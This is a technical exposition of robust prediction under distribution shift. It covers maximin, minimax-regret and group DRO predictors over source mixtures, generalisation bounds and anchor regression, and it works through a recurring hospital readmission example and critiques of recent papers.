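where the average is over the target's inputs. If q were known, the best predictor would be f_q, with a gain of E[f_q(X)²]. No predictor can therefore guarantee more than the smallest value of E[f_q(X)²] over all q. Call the weights that attain this minimum q*, and the corresponding average f*.

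It remains to show that the gain of f* is at least E[(f*)²] at every source. Since f* is the mixture closest to zero, a small step from f* towards any f_l cannot bring it closer to zero, so E[f* f_l] ≥ E[(f*)²]. The gain of f* at source l is 2E[f* f_l] − E[(f*)²], which is then at least E[(f*)²]. So f* is the maximin predictor, and it does no worse than predicting zero on any mixture.

To compute it, the learner fits a regression f_k at each source, estimates the averages Γ_kl = E[f_k(X) f_l(X)] over the target's inputs, and chooses the mixture weights q_k that minimise Σ_k Σ_l q_k q_l Γ_kl. This is a quadratic programme with one unknown per source, however complex the regressions are. The gain depends on the outcomes only through their mean, so the guarantee holds even if only the target's mean, and not its whole outcome distribution, is a mixture of those of the sources.

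The weights depend on the distribution of the target's inputs. Suppose there are two types of patient, with mean outcomes of 3 and 1 at the first source and 1 and 3 at the second. If half of the target's patients are of the first type, the sources get equal weights. If 60% are, the first source's weight falls to 0.3, and at 75% or more it is zero.

### Sources with means of 1, 2 and 4

With a single type of patient, each f_l is a number. Let the source means be 1, 2 and 4, with the same noise variance at each source. Minimising the worst squared error gives a prediction of 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. Maximising the worst gain over predicting zero gives 1, the mixture closest to zero.

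| | Source mean 1 | Source mean 2 | Source mean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error beyond noise, predicting 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Squared error beyond noise, predicting 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Gain over zero, predicting 2.5 | −1.25 | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| Gain over zero, predicting 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

At the source with mean 1, predicting 2.5 does worse than predicting 0. Predicting 1 always does better than predicting 0, but at the source with mean 4 its squared error is four times that of predicting 2.5.

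If the source means are −1, 2 and 4, the maximin prediction is 0, because some mixture of the sources has mean 0. Any positive prediction does worse than 0 at the source with mean −1, and any negative prediction does worse than 0 at the other two.

With several input variables, the same mechanism tends to keep effects that the sources share and remove those on which they disagree. For example, if two independent inputs with mean zero have coefficients 2 and 1 at one source and 2 and −3 at another, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give the maximin coefficients, 2 and 0. Guo used this property to look for genetic variants with stable effects on the growth of yeast colonies in different media. Some variants had a significant effect in one medium but no significant maximin effect, while the gene KRE33 appeared to affect growth across media. Conflicting effects are not always removed completely, because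 two sources leave only one weight to choose, and a single weight may not bring several coefficients to zero at once.

The maximin prediction depends on the choice of zero as the benchmark. If the outcomes were measured as differences from 3, the means would be −2, −1 and 1, and the maximin prediction would be 0, or 3 on the original scale. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo allow any fixed benchmark, and the maximin predictor is then the mixture closest to it. Zero is a natural benchmark for a treatment effect, where it means no effect. It is a poor benchmark for a readmission rate, and a hospital would do better to use its current forecast.

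### Regret and noisy sources

Wang, Bühlmann and Guo object to minimising the worst squared error because it favours noisy sources. In the example with means 1, 2 and 4, suppose the noise variance at the source with mean 1 is 6 higher than at the others. The prediction then falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and if the difference is 9 or more it is 1. For two sources, the weight on source 1 is

1/2 + (σ₁² − σ₂²) / (2E[(f₁(X) − f₂(X))²])

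cut off at 0 and 1, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise variances. (The paper's corollary for this case omits the 2 in the denominator, which its own general result requires.) No predictor can remove the noise, so there is little reason to let it decide the prediction.

Minimax regret avoids this by subtracting the error of the best predictor for each target. For a mixture with weights q, the best predictor is f_q, so the regret of f is E[(f_q(X) − f(X))²]. Regret is convex in the weights, though not linear, so its maximum is still at a single source. The solution is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the source regressions. For source means of 1, 2 and 4, the solution is 2.5 whatever the noise, and for −1, 2 and 4 it is 1.5.

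The maximin gain and minimax regret both ignore noise. The maximin predictor guarantees an improvement on a benchmark, while the regret predictor stays as close as possible to the best prediction for every mixture but may do worse than the benchmark on some of them.

Prior knowledge about the weights makes both predictors less conservative. If each of the three sources has a weight of at least 0.2, the worst permitted mixture includes all three instead of just one, and the target's mean lies between 1.8 and 3.0. The maximin prediction then rises from 1 to 1.8, and the regret prediction falls from 2.5 to 2.4.

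Wang, Bühlmann and Guo object that minimising regret is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known, for general convex restrictions on the weights, while the maximin problem stays easy. This matters only for complicated curved sets, not for simple lower and upper limits on the weights. They also object that, for a small ellipsoid around a prior guess, the regret predictor is the guess itself regardless of the ellipsoid's exact size, although the size is meant to express doubt about the guess. But errors in all directions count equally towards regret, so more doubt gives no reason to move away from the centre.

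### Estimating the weights and testing the method

Errors in the fitted regressions cause errors in Γ, and therefore in the weights. Suppose two source means at some input are 2 and 3 but the fitted values are 2.2 and 3.3. Their product is 7.26 instead of 6. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo estimate the error of each regression on held-out source records, reweighted to match the target's inputs. Here the estimated correction is 2.2 × 0.3 + 3.3 × 0.2 = 1.32, and subtracting it leaves 5.94. The remaining error of 0.06 is the product of the two regression errors, as in the doubly robust estimates for policy learning. The sources can also keep their records private and share only fitted models, although they need the target's inputs to estimate the density ratios.

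In simulations with three to ten sources, this method had a higher worst-case gain than pooled training, pooled training reweighted to the target's inputs, and group DRO. The method's objective is to maximise this gain. Group DRO also used a neural network while the other methods used XGBoost, so the choice of model may explain part of its lower gain.

Air pollution data from Beijing are a better test, because nobody constructed the targets as mixtures. The task was to predict the concentration of fine particles from the weather at 12 monitoring sites. Five sites served as sources and seven as targets, with separate models for each season from 2013 to 2016. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo report that their method had the highest worst-site gain in every season and year except winter 2015, when group DRO did slightly better. The sites are all in one city, however, so the results are little evidence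 of how the method would perform on a target further away.

A few labelled target cases can supply the prior knowledge about weights. In a simulation with four sources, where the true weights were 0.6 for one source and 0.133 for each of the others, Wang, Bühlmann and Guo estimated the weights from 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases and searched only near the estimate. This gave a higher gain at the target than searching over all weights. It also outperformed a model trained on the labelled cases alone, even with 100 of them. Searching close to equal weights, which were wrong here, did worse than using no prior knowledge. The target in this simulation was an exact mixture of the sources, so the labels were needed only to estimate the weights.

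### Conditional group DRO for classification

For class labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, and the robust predictor is no longer a simple average of source models. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study this case for classifiers in which the log odds are linear in X. With a yes/no outcome and coefficients θ, the problem is to choose the θ that minimises

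max over q of [S(θ) − Σ_l q_l θ·m_l]

Here S(θ) is the average of log(1 + e^{θ·X}) over the target's inputs. The vector m_l is the average of X × Y over the same inputs, with Y drawn from source l's p(Y|X). Each source therefore affects the problem only through its vector m_l.

With a single type of patient, m_l is the readmission rate, and the solution is the mixture whose rate is closest to 50%. Sources with rates of 30% and 60% give a prediction of 50%, much as sources of opposite sign gave a maximin prediction of zero.

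To estimate m_l, the learner fits a classifier at source l, multiplies its predicted probabilities by X, and averages the products over the target's inputs. It then corrects the average with weighted residuals from the source records, as for Γ. Mirror Prox solves the minimax problem. In each round, it takes a trial step that moves θ to lower the loss and q to raise it, and computes the slopes at the trial point. It then returns to the round's starting point and takes the actual step with those slopes. This makes θ and q less prone to circle around the solution.

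Let n be the number of records at the smallest source and d the number of inputs. A standard argument shows that the error of the estimated θ shrinks at the rate (d/n)^{1/4}, so halving the error takes 16 times as many records. Guo and colleagues improve the rate to √(d/n), so four times as many are enough. Their proof replaces S(θ) by a quadratic approximation near the solution, where explicit formulas are available. The proof requires far more unlabelled target cases than labelled source records, and n much larger than d³. The constant in the bound grows without limit as the vectors m_l approach linear dependence, for example when two sources become nearly identical.

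The estimated weights can be unstable even when the predictions are not. Suppose two sources have true means of 1 and 1.02, and each estimate is off by about 0.05. The maximin method puts all the weight on whichever source has the lower estimate, so the weights may flip from one sample to the next while the prediction hardly changes. Guo and colleagues found the same behaviour for classification in a simulation of two sources with 400 records each. The estimated weight of the first source ranged widely between 0 and 1 when the sources were similar, and was often exactly 0 when they differed strongly in only a few coefficients. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo suggest reading the weights as the importance of each source for a given target, but that reading is unsafe in both situations.

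Unstable weights also make the usual confidence intervals for θ invalid, because the estimates no longer follow a normal distribution. Guo and colleagues draw several hundred perturbed versions of the vectors m_l, compute the weights for each, and discard the extreme draws. They build an ordinary interval for each remaining set of weights and take the union of these intervals. With enough draws, at least one set is close to the correct weights, so the union has the stated coverage. In their simulations, these intervals had 95% coverage, while normal and bootstrap intervals covered θ less than 95% of the time when the weights were unstable or at the boundary.

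The paper's experiments are all simulations. In one of them, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case loss over the set of conditional mixtures than group DRO and pooled training did. The intervals are for the coefficients of the robust model and do not show whether the target is a mixture. Even if it is not, they shrink around the same values as records accumulate.

### The hospital example

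D's 25% lies outside the mixtures of A, B and C, which run from 10% to 18%, and the criteria disagree about what to predict:

| Criterion | Predicted rate | Extra log loss at D |
|---|---|---|
| Largest worst-case gain over predicting zero | 10% | 0.092 |
| Smallest worst-case regret, squared error | 14% | 0.042 |
| Smallest worst-case squared error or log loss | 18% | 0.015 |

Minimizing the worst squared error gives 18% because a yes/no outcome is noisier when its rate is closer to 50%. Predicting 18% is the best of these choices for D, but only because D's rate happens to lie on the side closer to 50%. Even so, the guarantee fails at D, where the expected log loss is 0.578, compared with at most 0.471 on any mixture.

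### What another source adds

Adding a source cannot shrink the set of mixtures, so it cannot lower the worst-case risk of a given predictor. If a fourth hospital has a readmission rate of 30%, the mixtures extend from 10% to 30% and include D. The prediction with the smallest worst-case log loss rises from 18% to 30%, and the guaranteed loss rises from 0.471 to 0.611. This guarantee holds at D, where the loss is 0.568. However, the new prediction is worse if the target resembles A, where the extra log loss would rise from 0.025 to 0.116.

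The effect of adding a source depends on the criterion. In the example with means 1, 2 and 4, a source with mean 10 moves the regret prediction from 2.5 to 5.5 and leaves the maximin prediction at 1. A source with mean −1 moves the regret prediction only to 1.5 but reduces the maximin prediction to 0, which removes the guaranteed gain. A source that lies within the existing mixtures changes neither prediction. For a single type of patient, a hospital with a rate of 12% would not enlarge the set of mixtures of A, B and C. With many types it could, because its pattern of rates across types may differ from every mixture of the others.

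Sampling error can widen the set too. Suppose 20 hospitals all have a true rate of 14% and each supplies 100 records. Their observed rates will typically run from about 8% to 21%, so the model is trained to handle differences that do not exist. Collecting more records per hospital would correct this, but adding hospitals of the same size would make it worse.

The worst case depends on the most extreme sources, so a single faulty source can badly distort the prediction. If another hospital with A's true rate of 10% recorded its outcomes the wrong way round, its apparent rate would be 90%. The mixtures would then run from 10% to 90%, and the prediction with the smallest worst-case log loss would be 50%, which we could have chosen without any data.

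## When the target is near the sources but not a mixture of them

Hospital D's rate of 25% lies 7 percentage points above the highest rate that any mixture of A, B and C can have. The guarantee for mixtures does not cover D, but a small step outside the mixtures can raise the risk only a little. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any joint mixture with weights q,

R_T(f) ≤ Σ_l q_l R_l(f) + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the target's joint distribution and the mixture's. With all the weight on C, the bound for D is 18% + 7% = 25%, which is exact. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove a version that replaces TV with transport distance, multiplied by a limit on how fast the loss can change.

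Computing either distance requires outcomes from D, because a distance that ignored them would miss a change in p(Y|X). Much of the theory therefore measures distance between input distributions, which can be estimated from unlabelled records, and puts any change in p(Y|X) into a separate term.

### The mixture-distance bound, term by term

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, study domain generalisation, where the learner has no target data at all, not even inputs. Each environment consists of an input distribution and a labelling function f(x) between 0 and 1, which here can stand for the probability of readmission. For a predictor h and an unseen target U, they prove

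R_U(h) ≤ Σ_l π_l R_l(h) + γ + ε + g

- The sum is the source error. Its weights π are those of the mixture whose inputs are closest to the target's.
- γ is the distance from the target's p(X) to that nearest mixture.
- ε is the largest distance between the p(X) of any two sources.
- g is the average gap between the target's labelling function and the π-weighted average of the sources' functions.

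The distance is like the d in the 2010 theorems, but it counts only regions where two predictors disagree by more than a threshold. It ranges from 0 to 2.

Suppose hospitals A and C are the only sources. As before, 80% of A's patients and 20% of C's are of the first type, and A's readmission rates are 10% for the first type and 40% for the second. At the target, 90% of patients are of the first type, and the rates are 25% and 55%. The loss is again 1 for a readmission. The nearest mixture is A alone, so the source error is 16%, γ is 0.2, ε is 1.2 and g is 0.15. These four terms add up to a bound of 171%, while the true risk is 28%.

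Most of the excess comes from ε, which is often unnecessary. When p(Y|X) is the same everywhere, the risk on the nearest mixture equals the weighted source error, so only γ is needed to get from the mixture to the target. Albuquerque and colleagues keep ε even in their corollary for a target that is an exact mixture with a shared labelling function, where the target risk equals the weighted source error.

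The term is better justified when the weights are fixed in advance, for example by the number of records from each source. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) proves a bound of this kind. The bound includes half of each distance, and ε accounts for the difference between the fixed weights and the unknown best ones. It replaces g with a weighted average of the joint errors λ from the 2010 theorems, with one λ for each source-target pair.

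In the running example, which has a single patient type, γ and ε are both zero because all the hospitals have the same p(X). D's inputs are an exact mixture of the sources' inputs, but its outcomes are not. The whole difference is therefore measured by g, which is 0.07 with all the weight on C and 0.15 with all of it on A. A learner can estimate ε from the source inputs and γ once it has target inputs, but it needs target labels to estimate g or λ. Albuquerque and colleagues note that g is zero under covariate shift, which most applications assume. Sicilia and colleagues assume that λ is small.

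### Aligning the sources

Without target data, training can reduce only one of these distances, ε. Albuquerque and colleagues train a network that recodes the inputs, a classifier that predicts the label from the recoded inputs, and one discriminator per source that identifies that source's cases. They train the recoding network to improve the classifier's predictions while making the discriminators less accurate.

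On a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with each style in turn as the unseen target, this raised average accuracy from 71.6% with ordinary training to 73.6%. Both figures are for model versions chosen using labelled target data. When versions were chosen by source accuracy instead, the method's average fell to 65.6%.

A test on brain recordings is closer to the problem of a changing p(Y|X), because the relation between the signal and a person's emotional state probably differs from person to person. The task was to classify three emotional states, with 15 people as the environments. Alignment raised accuracy from 52.0% to 55.8% when the model was selected using source data. Ordinary training reached 56.8% when the model was selected using target labels, so a little labelled target data helped at least as much as alignment.

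Sicilia and colleagues point out that aligning the sources shrinks the set of their mixtures, which may leave the target further outside that set. They therefore add a training step that makes the sources more diverse again, and report better accuracy.

They also show that the bound stays valid for some reference sets larger than the set of mixtures, which can reduce γ. In their example, one source is uniform on 0 to 2, the other is uniform on 2 to 4, and the target is uniform on 1 to 3. The target's distance from the nearest mixture is 1, but a larger set contains the target, so the distance falls to zero. However, the bound also includes half the distance between the two sources. That distance is 2, the maximum, so this term alone brings the bound to 100%.

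Yeom and colleagues align the classes instead, pulling each case towards the average position of its class in the other environments. They bound the remaining feature shift by the sum of the alignment loss, the scatter within the sources and the diameter of the feature space. No transport distance can exceed the diameter, so the bound holds however large the alignment loss is. It therefore gives no reason to expect that lowering the loss reduces the shift.

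### The Rényi extension

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, a paper first presented in 2009, multiply the source error by a factor for distance instead of adding the distance to it. They extend the guarantee for the distribution-weighted rule, which weights each source's predictor by how likely the input is to come from that source. For α > 1, define

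d_α(P||Q) = (Σ_x P(x)^α / Q(x)^{α−1})^{1/(α−1)}

The logarithm of d_α is the Rényi divergence, which approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2, d_α is the average density ratio under P, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the largest density ratio. If each source predictor has a loss of at most ε on its own source, and no single loss exceeds M, then some distribution-weighted rule satisfies

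loss at the target ≤ (d_α ε)^{(α−1)/α} M^{1/α}

where d_α compares the target's p(X) with the nearest mixture. If the learner does not know the target's p(X), the same bound holds with a slightly larger ε.

Suppose ε is 5%, M is 1 and a rare type makes up 1% of the nearest mixture. The table shows how the bound grows with the rare type's share at the target. The last column gives the highest possible error, which occurs when the rule is wrong on every rare case.

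| Rare type's share at the target | Bound, α = 2 | Bound, α → ∞ | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 24% | 25% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 14% |
| 20% | 48% | 100% | 23% |

The best α is large when the target is near the mixtures and smaller when it is further away. But as α approaches 1, the bound approaches M whatever the source error, so this method gives no useful bound for KL divergence itself. The exponential tilt works better for KL.

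The bounds in the table are loose because they use only one number to describe the shift, and they can't be improved much without more information. For example, with 0-1 loss, d_2 = 4 and ε = 5%, the upper bound on the error is 45%, and Mansour and colleagues construct a target within that distance on which the error is 39%.

The theorem assumes one labelling function for all environments. If the functions differ, but each source's function has a loss of at most η on the target's inputs, the bound for k sources grows by kη. As with g, the learner cannot estimate η without target labels. The inequality behind the theorem also holds for joint distributions of X and Y. For D and C, the largest density ratio is 25/18, or about 1.39, and multiplying it by 18% gives the correct 25%, but only someone who knows D's rate can calculate that ratio.

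### A KL margin around the mixtures

To allow for changes in p(Y|X) directly, one can draw a KL ball around every mixture of the source conditionals and use the union of these balls as the uncertainty set. D's divergence is 0.092 from A, 0.042 from B, and 0.015 from C, the nearest mixture. A set built around the mixtures can therefore include D with about a sixth of the radius needed for a ball around A.

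A smaller radius does not always mean a smaller set. Suppose the hospitals also treat a second type of patient, whose rate is 40% at all three sources. For the table, we limit the divergence for each type and use the smallest radius that includes D's 25% for the first type.

| Centre of the set | Radius | Rates allowed, first type | Highest rate allowed, second type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.092 | 0.3% to 25% | 61% |
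| B alone | 0.042 | 5.1% to 25% | 54% |
| All mixtures of A, B and C | 0.015 | 5.2% to 25% | 49% |

For the first type, the ball around B and the set around the mixtures allow almost the same rates. For the second type, the set around the mixtures allows a narrower range, because the sources agree and mixing them leaves the rate unchanged except for the small margin. Using the mixtures therefore helps most when new environments differ in the same ways as the old ones. If D had instead been unusual in its rate for the second type, the source data would not have shown that kind of variation, and the radius would have had to be as large as for B alone.

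Without the margin, the worst mixture is always a single source, but adding the margin can make a blend the worst centre. This is because a blend's losses are more spread out, and tilting raises the expected loss more when losses are spread out. Suppose the loss is always 0.3 at one source, and at another it is 1 with probability 20% and otherwise 0. With a radius of 0.05, the worst-case losses at the two sources are 0.300 and 0.335, but the equal mixture has a worst case of 0.348, so a learner who checks only the sources would underestimate the risk.

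### Two methods from 2026

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine mixtures with a margin, but they put the margin around the inputs. Their set contains every target whose p(Y|X) is a mixture of the conditionals estimated at the sources and whose inputs are the observed target inputs, each moved by at most ε₁. The distance is measured after a network has recoded the inputs. A second limit, ε₂, shrinks the set by keeping the mixture weights near a starting guess. With one type of patient the inputs cannot move, so the rates still run from 10% to 18% and exclude D.

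Training uses the target's unlabelled cases, each with label probabilities blended from the source models. Each round has three steps:

1. Move the recoded inputs, within ε₁, in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Shift weight towards the sources whose label probabilities give the highest loss.
3. Adjust the classifier to lower the loss that results.

Kim and colleagues present the quantity this procedure minimises as an upper bound on the true worst case. The bound holds only if the label probabilities change little within a distance of ε₁, because the procedure moves an input but keeps its old label probabilities. For example, moving an input would not raise the loss of a classifier that ignores its input, even if the likely label were different at the new position.

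The reported gains in the experiments are large. The table shows accuracy at the target. The first two rows use ten unlabelled images per digit. The competitors do not include a method that trained on labelled target data.

| Task | Source training only | Best competitor | Kim and colleagues, tuned with target labels | Tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 59.6% | 66.8% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
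| Postal digits → handwritten digits | 60.4% | 87.0% | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 48.4% | 61.4% | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Celebrity photos | 35.5% | 63.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Coloured digits | 0.9% | 4.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |

For the digits, tuning used ten labelled target images per class, the same number as the unlabelled images available for training. The competing methods had the same help, so the last column is a hard test for the new method, which still outperforms them. In the last three rows, the target is one of four groups that combine a label with a misleading attribute. If the groups are the usual pairs of two labels and two attributes, every target case has the same label, and always predicting that label would score 100%. In that case, those rows can't show whether the classifier still tells the labels apart.

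None of the experiments used several real sources. Kim and colleagues drew ten random subsamples from a single source and treated each as an environment, hoping that some would resemble distinct subpopulations. Large random subsamples are too alike for that. A group that makes up 5% of the source will usually make up between 3.6% and 6.4% of a subsample of 1,000. When target data were scarce, accuracy depended much more on ε₁ than on ε₂, which suggests that the margin on the inputs mattered more than the mixture of conditionals.

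*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) uses one source and requires the target to lie in two balls, one around the source's joint distribution and the other around a reference distribution that pairs the target's inputs with the source's p(Y|X). The method does not assume covariate shift, because the radius of the second ball allows p(Y|X) to change.

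In the two-type comparison of B and D from the diagnosis of performance drops, most of B's patients are of the first type and most of D's are of the second. The joint divergence of D from B is 0.92, of which 0.83 comes from p(X). A ball around B that just includes D has a worst-case readmission rate of 77%. The reference, which applies B's rates to D's patients, has a readmission rate of 22%. D's divergence from this reference is only 0.09, and a ball of that radius around it has a worst case of 41%, which is D's actual rate. The match is this close because the radii are calculated from D's true outcomes. The comparison still shows how much higher the worst case becomes when the ball is centred on the source and has to cover a change in p(X) that is already visible in the records.

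When both balls use KL divergence, the worst case has a simple form. Each source case gets a weight proportional to

w(x)^a × e^{ℓ/c}

where w(x) is the density ratio of the inputs, ℓ is the loss, and a, between 0 and 1, and c depend on the radii. At a = 0 the target's inputs have no influence, while values near 1 give nearly full reweighting. At a = 1/2, a type that is four times as common at the target counts double. This moderation is useful if the target's input data are noisy. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar also combine a KL ball around the source with a Hellinger ball around the reference. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, and it stays finite even for outcomes that the reference rules out. This combination dampens large density ratios too, but only by a logarithmic factor, so very large ratios keep more of their weight than with two KL balls.

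The robust risk bounds the target risk only if the target lies in both balls, and Kepplinger and Vidyashankar acknowledge that unlabelled target data cannot confirm this. Their finite-sample bounds cover a simpler predictor, trained with weights that do not depend on the loss, rather than the one that minimises the worst-case risk. They also prove that a regression method with such weights converges to the source's regression function, which is correct for the target only if the target has the same regression function. Their experiment corrupts the target's inputs in clothing images, so it is more informative about bad input data than about changes in p(Y|X).

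### Weights below zero

A target may also lie beyond the sources on a line through them. Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and co-authors proposed in 2020, lets the mixture weights fall below zero as long as they still sum to one. If no weight may be lower than −a, the worst case over L sources is

(1 + La) × (highest source risk) − a × (sum of the source risks)

For A, B and C, a = 1 gives 4 × 18% − 42% = 30%. The formula reaches D's 25% at a = 0.58. It assumes that D differs from C in the same direction as C differs from A and B.

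Some of these combinations are not distributions. With a weight of 2.5 on A and −1.5 on C, the readmission rate would be −2%. The worst case remains an upper limit for any real target in the set, but it may be higher than any real environment could reach.

The method favours predictors whose risks are similar across sources, usually by penalising the variance of those risks. Suppose one predictor has risks of 10% and 18% at two sources, and another has 17% and 18%. The first does at least as well on every mixture of the sources. But if weights can go down to −1, its worst-case risk is 26%, compared with 19% for the second, so risk extrapolation chooses the second. That choice makes sense only if the gap between environments is likely to keep widening. If outcomes at one hospital are just noisier, equalising the risks makes predictions worse at the other without protecting anyone.

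### Environments drawn at random

One can assume that sources and target are random draws from a common population of environments, instead of limiting the distance to the target. Blanchard and co-authors developed a theory of learning under this assumption, aiming for low average risk over the population. Albuquerque and colleagues start from the same model but warn that, in practice, there are too few sources to give a useful estimate of that average.

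The number of environments sets the limit, because each hospital is a single draw however many patients it has. The rates at A, B and C have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so their average has a standard error of about 2.3 points as an estimate for all hospitals. With 100 records per hospital, the standard error would be about 3.1 points. Adding records from the same three hospitals cannot bring it below 2.3, but using twelve hospitals would halve that minimum.

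An average is also a poor guide to the next hospital. Eastwood and co-authors proposed in 2022 to minimise a quantile of the risk across environments, for example the level that the risk stays below in 90% of them. This lies between the average and the worst case, but high quantiles need many environments. If A, B, C and D are random draws, D has a one in four chance of having the highest rate, so its 25% is not very surprising. For a predictor chosen in advance, the chance that the next environment is worse than all L sources is 1/(L + 1), so reducing it to 5% takes 19 sources. Being 95% confident that at most 5% of all environments are worse than the worst source takes 59 sources. A predictor trained on those sources will perform better on them than on new ones, so it needs even more sources or a separate set of environments for checking.

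With many environments, p(X) can provide information about p(Y|X). Blanchard and co-authors give the predictor all the inputs sampled from the new environment, as well as the individual case. If hospitals with older patients also tend to have higher readmission rates for patients of any given age, the age mix at a new hospital helps to predict its p(Y|X). Each hospital provides only one data point for learning this pattern, so three hospitals are far too few.

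The random-draw assumption requires no radius and allows occasional targets far from every source. But it fails if the hospitals that share data differ systematically from those that later use the model, for example by being larger or having better records. If readmission rates follow a trend, successive years are not random draws either.

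## Limiting the direction of change as well as its size

A KL radius, or a margin around the mixtures, limits how far the target may move but not in which direction. A given cause usually changes p(Y|X) in a particular direction. A learner who knows or can estimate that direction can prepare for large changes along it without preparing for large changes in every other direction. Hospital D has a single patient type, so its readmission rate can only go up or down, and this section therefore needs an example in which X takes more than one value.

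### Changes that no known cause would produce

Let Y be the length of a hospital stay and X the number of days the patient spends on a drip, each measured as a difference from its overall average. Two source hospitals supply records that follow

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H is the severity of the illness, which nobody records. Severity and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A, the hospital's prescribing policy, is 1 at the source where doctors keep patients on a drip a day longer than average, and −1 at the other. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives the equations as an abstract example.

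At a hospital with policy t, patients who spend x days on a drip stay 2x − t days on average, with a variance of 3. Where doctors prescribe drips more freely (higher t), patients who spend x days on one tend to be less ill, so their expected stay is shorter. A new policy therefore changes p(Y|X), even though the effects of treatment and severity stay the same. The KL divergence from a hospital with the average policy (t = 0) is t²/6 at every x, or 0.83 for t = √5 ≈ 2.24.

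A KL ball of radius 0.83 at each x includes this change, but it also lets the mean stay move by up to 2.24 days in either direction, separately for each x. Stays could lengthen for patients with three days on a drip and shorten for those with four, which no prescribing policy would cause. Because the mean can move equally far in both directions, the robust prediction under squared error remains 2x, with a worst-case error of 12.2. A predictor designed only for changes in prescribing can keep the error below 4.5 for every policy up to 2.24 days from the average. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) makes the same criticism of divergence balls in general and adds that the problem is worst when there are many variables.

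### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues call a variable an anchor if, like A, it influences the other variables but isn't influenced by them. It might be the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. In their model, the inputs, the outcome and any hidden variables are linear functions of one another, the anchor and some noise. In a new environment, a shift v replaces the anchor's contribution to each equation, and everything else stays the same.

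For a linear predictor with coefficients b, let μ_e(b) be the mean of the residual Y − bX in environment e, σ_e²(b) its variance there, and w_e the environment's share of the records. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

Σ_e w_e σ_e²(b) + γ Σ_e w_e μ_e(b)²

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, because a mean squared residual is the variance plus the squared mean. A larger γ penalises predictors that are wrong on average in some environments.

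Their main theorem is that this objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. The set contains every v for which vvᵀ is at most γ times the average of the same matrix over the source shifts. The target may therefore shift in the directions in which the sources differ, by up to √γ times the typical source shift. The proof uses the model's linearity, which makes the residual a combination of noise terms plus the same combination of the shifts, c·v. The noise contributes a variance that does not depend on v, and the shift contributes (c·v)². The largest permitted value of (c·v)² is γ times its average over the sources, which is the penalty term.

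In the drip example, the residual has variance (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 and squared mean (1 − b)² at both sources. The best slope is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

| | γ = 1 (ordinary regression) | γ = 5 | γ → ∞ (invariance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Squared error at policy 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| At policy 1, as at a source | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| At policy 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
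| At policy 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

With γ = 5, the error is at most 4.43 for any policy between −2.24 and 2.24, but it adds 0.8 to the error at a hospital with average policy. Of the three slopes, ordinary regression is best for policies up to about 1.5 days from the average, γ = 5 from there to about 3.5 days, and invariance beyond that.

The objective can also be interpreted without the model of shifts. If X, Y and A are jointly normal, minimising it with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor A.

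### Invariance as the limiting case

As γ grows, the penalty pushes the mean residual towards zero in every environment. In the drip example, the slope of 1 makes it exactly zero in each one, so its error is 5 whatever the policy. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) restates the general requirement for full invariance, that some predictor has a mean residual of zero at every source. No such predictor exists when there is one input and the average values of X and Y at three hospitals don't lie on a line.

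In the drip example the invariant slope is also the causal effect of a day on a drip, but the two can differ. Suppose the source hospitals prescribed alike and one of them treated sicker patients, so that A entered the equation for H. A unit of severity adds one day on a drip and three days of stay, so the invariant slope would be 3. The causal slope of 1 would have an error of 5 + 4t² at a hospital whose patients were t units sicker. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example of this kind, where the causal effect predicts worse than ordinary regression for every size of shift. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also has a case where the limit differs from the causal solution. Neither example is evidence against using invariance to predict, because the theorem is about shifts like those in the sources, not about causes.

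If γ = 0 and γ → ∞ give the same coefficients, so does every value in between, and the choice of γ makes no difference. If full invariance is also possible, the error stays constant under any shift in the directions seen. Here the two slopes are 2 and 1, so the choice of γ matters.

### Rare shifts

Raising γ enlarges the set of permitted shifts by the same factor in every direction. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which environments with 90% of the records have a shift of size 1 along one axis, and those with the other 10% have a shift of size 3 along another. The average squared shift is 0.9 along both axes, so covering the rare shifts takes γ = 10. This also guards against shifts of size 3 along the first axis, where the observed shifts have size 1.

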